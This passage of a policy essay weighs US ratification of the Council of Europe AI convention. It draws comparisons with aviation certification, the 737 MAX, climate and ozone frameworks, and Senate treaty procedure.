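An equivalent system for AI might begin with a standard for test environments that requires developers to keep models with strong hacking skills off the internet and have an outsider check the isolation. The US currently could not apply even this simple standard to every developer. Congress gave the FAA power to certify aircraft and airlines, but it has given no agency similar power over frontier models. A treaty modeled on the aviation system would need a stronger domestic agency than the US has, rather than replacing one as some fear.

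Aviation standards also work because an aircraft has to land somewhere, and officials there can refuse it permission. The EU can similarly threaten to exclude a company's model from its market, but no country can keep out an open-weight model that its citizens have already downloaded.

Countries also have less to bargain with on AI than on aviation. Nearly every country with an airline needs other countries to accept its flights, so it has a reason to accept theirs. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so they can't offer the US much access to models. But American companies want foreign customers, who make up most of their users, so other governments have some bargaining power if they act together.

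Speed is another difficulty, since ICAO typically takes about two years to develop a standard. If the trend that the UN's scientific panel described continued, AI agents would handle tasks about 11 to 64 times larger by the end of those two years. A rule about isolating test environments might still work by then, but a list of dangerous abilities would probably be out of date.

Even in aviation, relying on the manufacturer's home regulator has failed badly. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on its work. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and dozens of other countries did so before the FAA. Defenders of national control can point out that the treaty left those countries free to ground the aircraft, but critics can answer that passengers had depended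 on one American agency's judgment, much as people abroad now depend on the US to supervise its AI companies.

### Too weak for frontier models

When the first governments signed the AI convention, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported that commentators said it lacked ways to enforce its rules and created loopholes. The criticism is strongest for frontier models, which the text never mentions. The convention's focus on human rights suits a biased welfare program much better than a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A lawyer could argue that a pathogen threatens the right to life, but the treaty sets no test for a developer to pass and no deadline for reporting an accident. China took no part in the negotiations, so the convention also does nothing about verification between rivals.

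In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) traced the drafts and found that negotiators had lowered the level of protection, partly by regulating companies only indirectly. But she argues that general wording doesn't necessarily weaken the duties, because human rights law can specify what they require. Her argument is more convincing in Europe, where a court can develop the law case by case, than in the United States, which does not accept that court's jurisdiction.

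The drafters wrote a framework of broad principles for reasons given in a preparatory study: detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules could obstruct innovation, and states would accept a framework more readily. American officials now make largely the same arguments against binding rules. The negotiators accepted these arguments and still wrote a treaty, but it requires much less of AI developers than the critics want.

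National governments have not filled the gap themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied jurisdictions that have influence over AI but no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Most of the bodies responsible for AI were given their mandates before general-purpose models existed. Reliance on existing agencies, with its limits, is therefore common well outside the US.

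### Duties that grow

Opponents of treaties see danger even in weak duties, because a framework can lead to stricter agreements. Governments agreed a framework on the ozone layer in 1985 that required no cuts in any chemical, then added the Montreal Protocol two years later. The 1992 climate framework led to binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The preamble of the Council of Europe convention also allows for further agreements on specific issues.

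Kyoto also shows the limit of this argument. The United States was a party to the climate framework but never joined the protocol, so it was not bound by the protocol's targets. The AI convention protects its parties in a similar way. An amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, so the US could block any change to its duties. The US could also leave on three months' notice, which reassures opponents but makes the treaty a weak restraint on a president who wants to abandon a safeguard.

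Informal growth is harder to prevent. The conference's recommendations are not binding, but the drafters expect parties to consider them in good faith. American officials would have to report on their AI policy to other governments, and domestic campaigners would quote the resulting criticism in court and in Congress. An opponent can fairly call this foreign supervision, but it is mild, and less intrusive than the ICAO audits that the United States has accepted for decades.

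### What Senate consent would require

To ratify a treaty in the ordinary way, the president sends the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee studies it and votes on whether to recommend approval. The full Senate then votes, and because approval takes two-thirds of those present, 34 senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote. The Senate may attach conditions, such as its own reading of a disputed clause, though the AI convention allows only one reservation, which respects the division of powers in federal states. The president can still decline to ratify after the Senate approves.

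Biden did not send the convention to the Senate before he left office. Democrats will control the Senate from January, but they can't approve a treaty the president has not submitted, and they would need many Republican votes if he submitted it.

The UN's disability convention shows how hard it can be to win the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs. The convention drew on American law, and its supporters said the US would hardly have to change anything. Opponents warned that a UN committee would interfere in American families' decisions, including those about home schooling. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short.

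Approval would not necessarily give an American agency any new power. The Senate usually declares that human rights treaties are not "self-executing", which means courts can't enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. If the US ratified the AI convention on those terms, the FTC's powers would not change, and Congress would still have to decide whether they were enough.

Presidents who avoid the two-thirds Senate vote rely either on ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress or, in some cases, on existing legal authority. The Obama administration used existing authority to join the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013, because it judged that American law already met the treaty's requirements. A future president could try this with the AI convention. The more fully existing law meets the convention's requirements, the easier this would be to defend legally, but the less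 joining would change in the United States.

The US already belongs to one Council of Europe treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, that relies heavily on the Justice Department. The US helped negotiate the treaty, signed it in 2001 and ratified it in 2006 with the Senate's consent. Each party must have laws against hacking and a contact point that answers urgent requests from foreign investigators at any hour. The Justice Department's computer crime section runs the US contact point. Its prosecutors still apply American law in American courts, and the treaty lets them ask dozens of other countries to preserve evidence before someone deletes it.
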